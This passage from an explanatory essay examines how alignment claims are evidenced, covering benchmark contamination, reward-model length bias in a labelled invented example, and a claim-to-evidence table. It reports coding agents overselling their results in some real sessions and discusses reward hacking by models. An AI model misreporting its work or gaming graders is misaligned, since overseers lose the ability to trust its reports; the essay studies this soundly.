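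Training on material that resembles the test can also inflate a score. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed, and tested it on ArenaHard, whose 500 questions resemble those on Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from 0% to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this involved no human votes, so it doesn't show that the same training would raise a model's public ranking. The result is still a warning about automatic tests, because developers can raise a model's ArenaHard score without improving the model much elsewhere, even though ArenaHard's ranking of existing models has a 98.6% correlation with the public's.

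Wahi distinguishes between changing the questions and changing the judge, two remedies that are easy to confuse. Testing on new questions with the same judge can reveal that a system has memorized the old ones, but not that it has learned a trick that works on that judge for any question. A new judge on the same questions can reveal the trick but may miss the memorization. A panel of AI judges, like an ensemble of reward models, helps only where their biases differ.

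### An invented case, worked through

Suppose a developer trains two policies from the same starting point with the same settings, one using an old reward model and the other using a new one. An AI judge compares their answers, and fact-checkers check 1,000 answers from each. The samples are large enough that chance does not explain the differences.

| Measure | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 70% | 75% |
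| Policy's win rate against the old policy | 50% | 62% |
| Average length of an answer | 250 words | 350 words |
| Factual errors in 1,000 answers | 200 | 350 |

The developer announces that a more accurate reward model has produced a better-aligned policy. The first thing to check is where the 5 points of accuracy came from. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 60% of the held-out pairs. The old reward model was right on 70% of pairs, whether the longer or the shorter answer won. The new one is right on 85% of pairs when the longer answer won, but on only 60% when the shorter one did. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%. It predicts these raters better, but only by relying more on length.

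Next, the developer prompts the old policy to write answers 40% longer, and the judge prefers these to its usual answers 58% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, the extra length is worth 0.32 points, while the new policy's lead is 0.49. If the effects add up, the new policy has a remaining lead of 0.17 points and should beat the old policy with longer answers about 54% of the time. So most of the gain comes from length, though perhaps not all of it.

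The longer answers contain more errors than their length alone would explain. At the old rate of 0.8 per 1,000 words, they would have contained 280 errors, but they contain 350, or 1.0 per 1,000 words.

The developer can fairly say that the new reward model predicts the raters' choices better on these pairs, and that the judge prefers the new policy's answers. Only the reward model changed, so it probably also caused the extra length and errors, though repeated training runs would make this more certain. The new reward model also rewards length more strongly, which would explain most of the gain in wins, so the results don't show that its accuracy caused the gain.

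They also don't show that users are worse off. The longer answers may contain more useful facts, and the extra errors could be minor, such as wrong dates, or serious, such as wrong doses. To find out, the developer could have specialists compare the old and new policies' answers, with twenty minutes per question and access to references. If the specialists prefer the old policy's answers 57% of the time, the claim of better alignment fails for these questions, even though the announced accuracy and win rate were both correct.

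### Which evidence fits which claim?

Even specialists judge only the answer they are shown, and some failures appear only when the answer is used. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined records of real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely oversold their results in 1.8% of sessions. A user who saw only the agent's final message would probably have approved of it. But each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. To compare two models by outcomes, a developer would have to assign users to them at random and later check whether the work held up.

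The strongest claims are about why a model behaves well. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers the low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models under the line "The end of reward hacking?" Low rates are evidence that reward hacking has ended only if what the grader rewards in the tests conflicts with what the user wants.

| Wording of the claim | Least evidence that supports it |
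|---|---|
| "The reward model is more accurate" | Held-out labels from identified kinds of raters, on outputs from the policy it will train |
| "Training raised the reward" | The reward curve, which supports nothing further |
| "The method separates chosen from rejected answers" | Both answers' probabilities before and after training, on held-out pairs |
| "People prefer its answers" | Blind votes by people on new prompts, using the released model, with length and style controlled |
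| "Its answers are better" | Judgment by people with enough time, expertise and access to sources, plus counts of errors |
| "It serves users better" | Outcomes measured after use, with users assigned to models at random |
| "It acts on what users want" | The evidence for serving users better, plus tests in which grader and user want different things |
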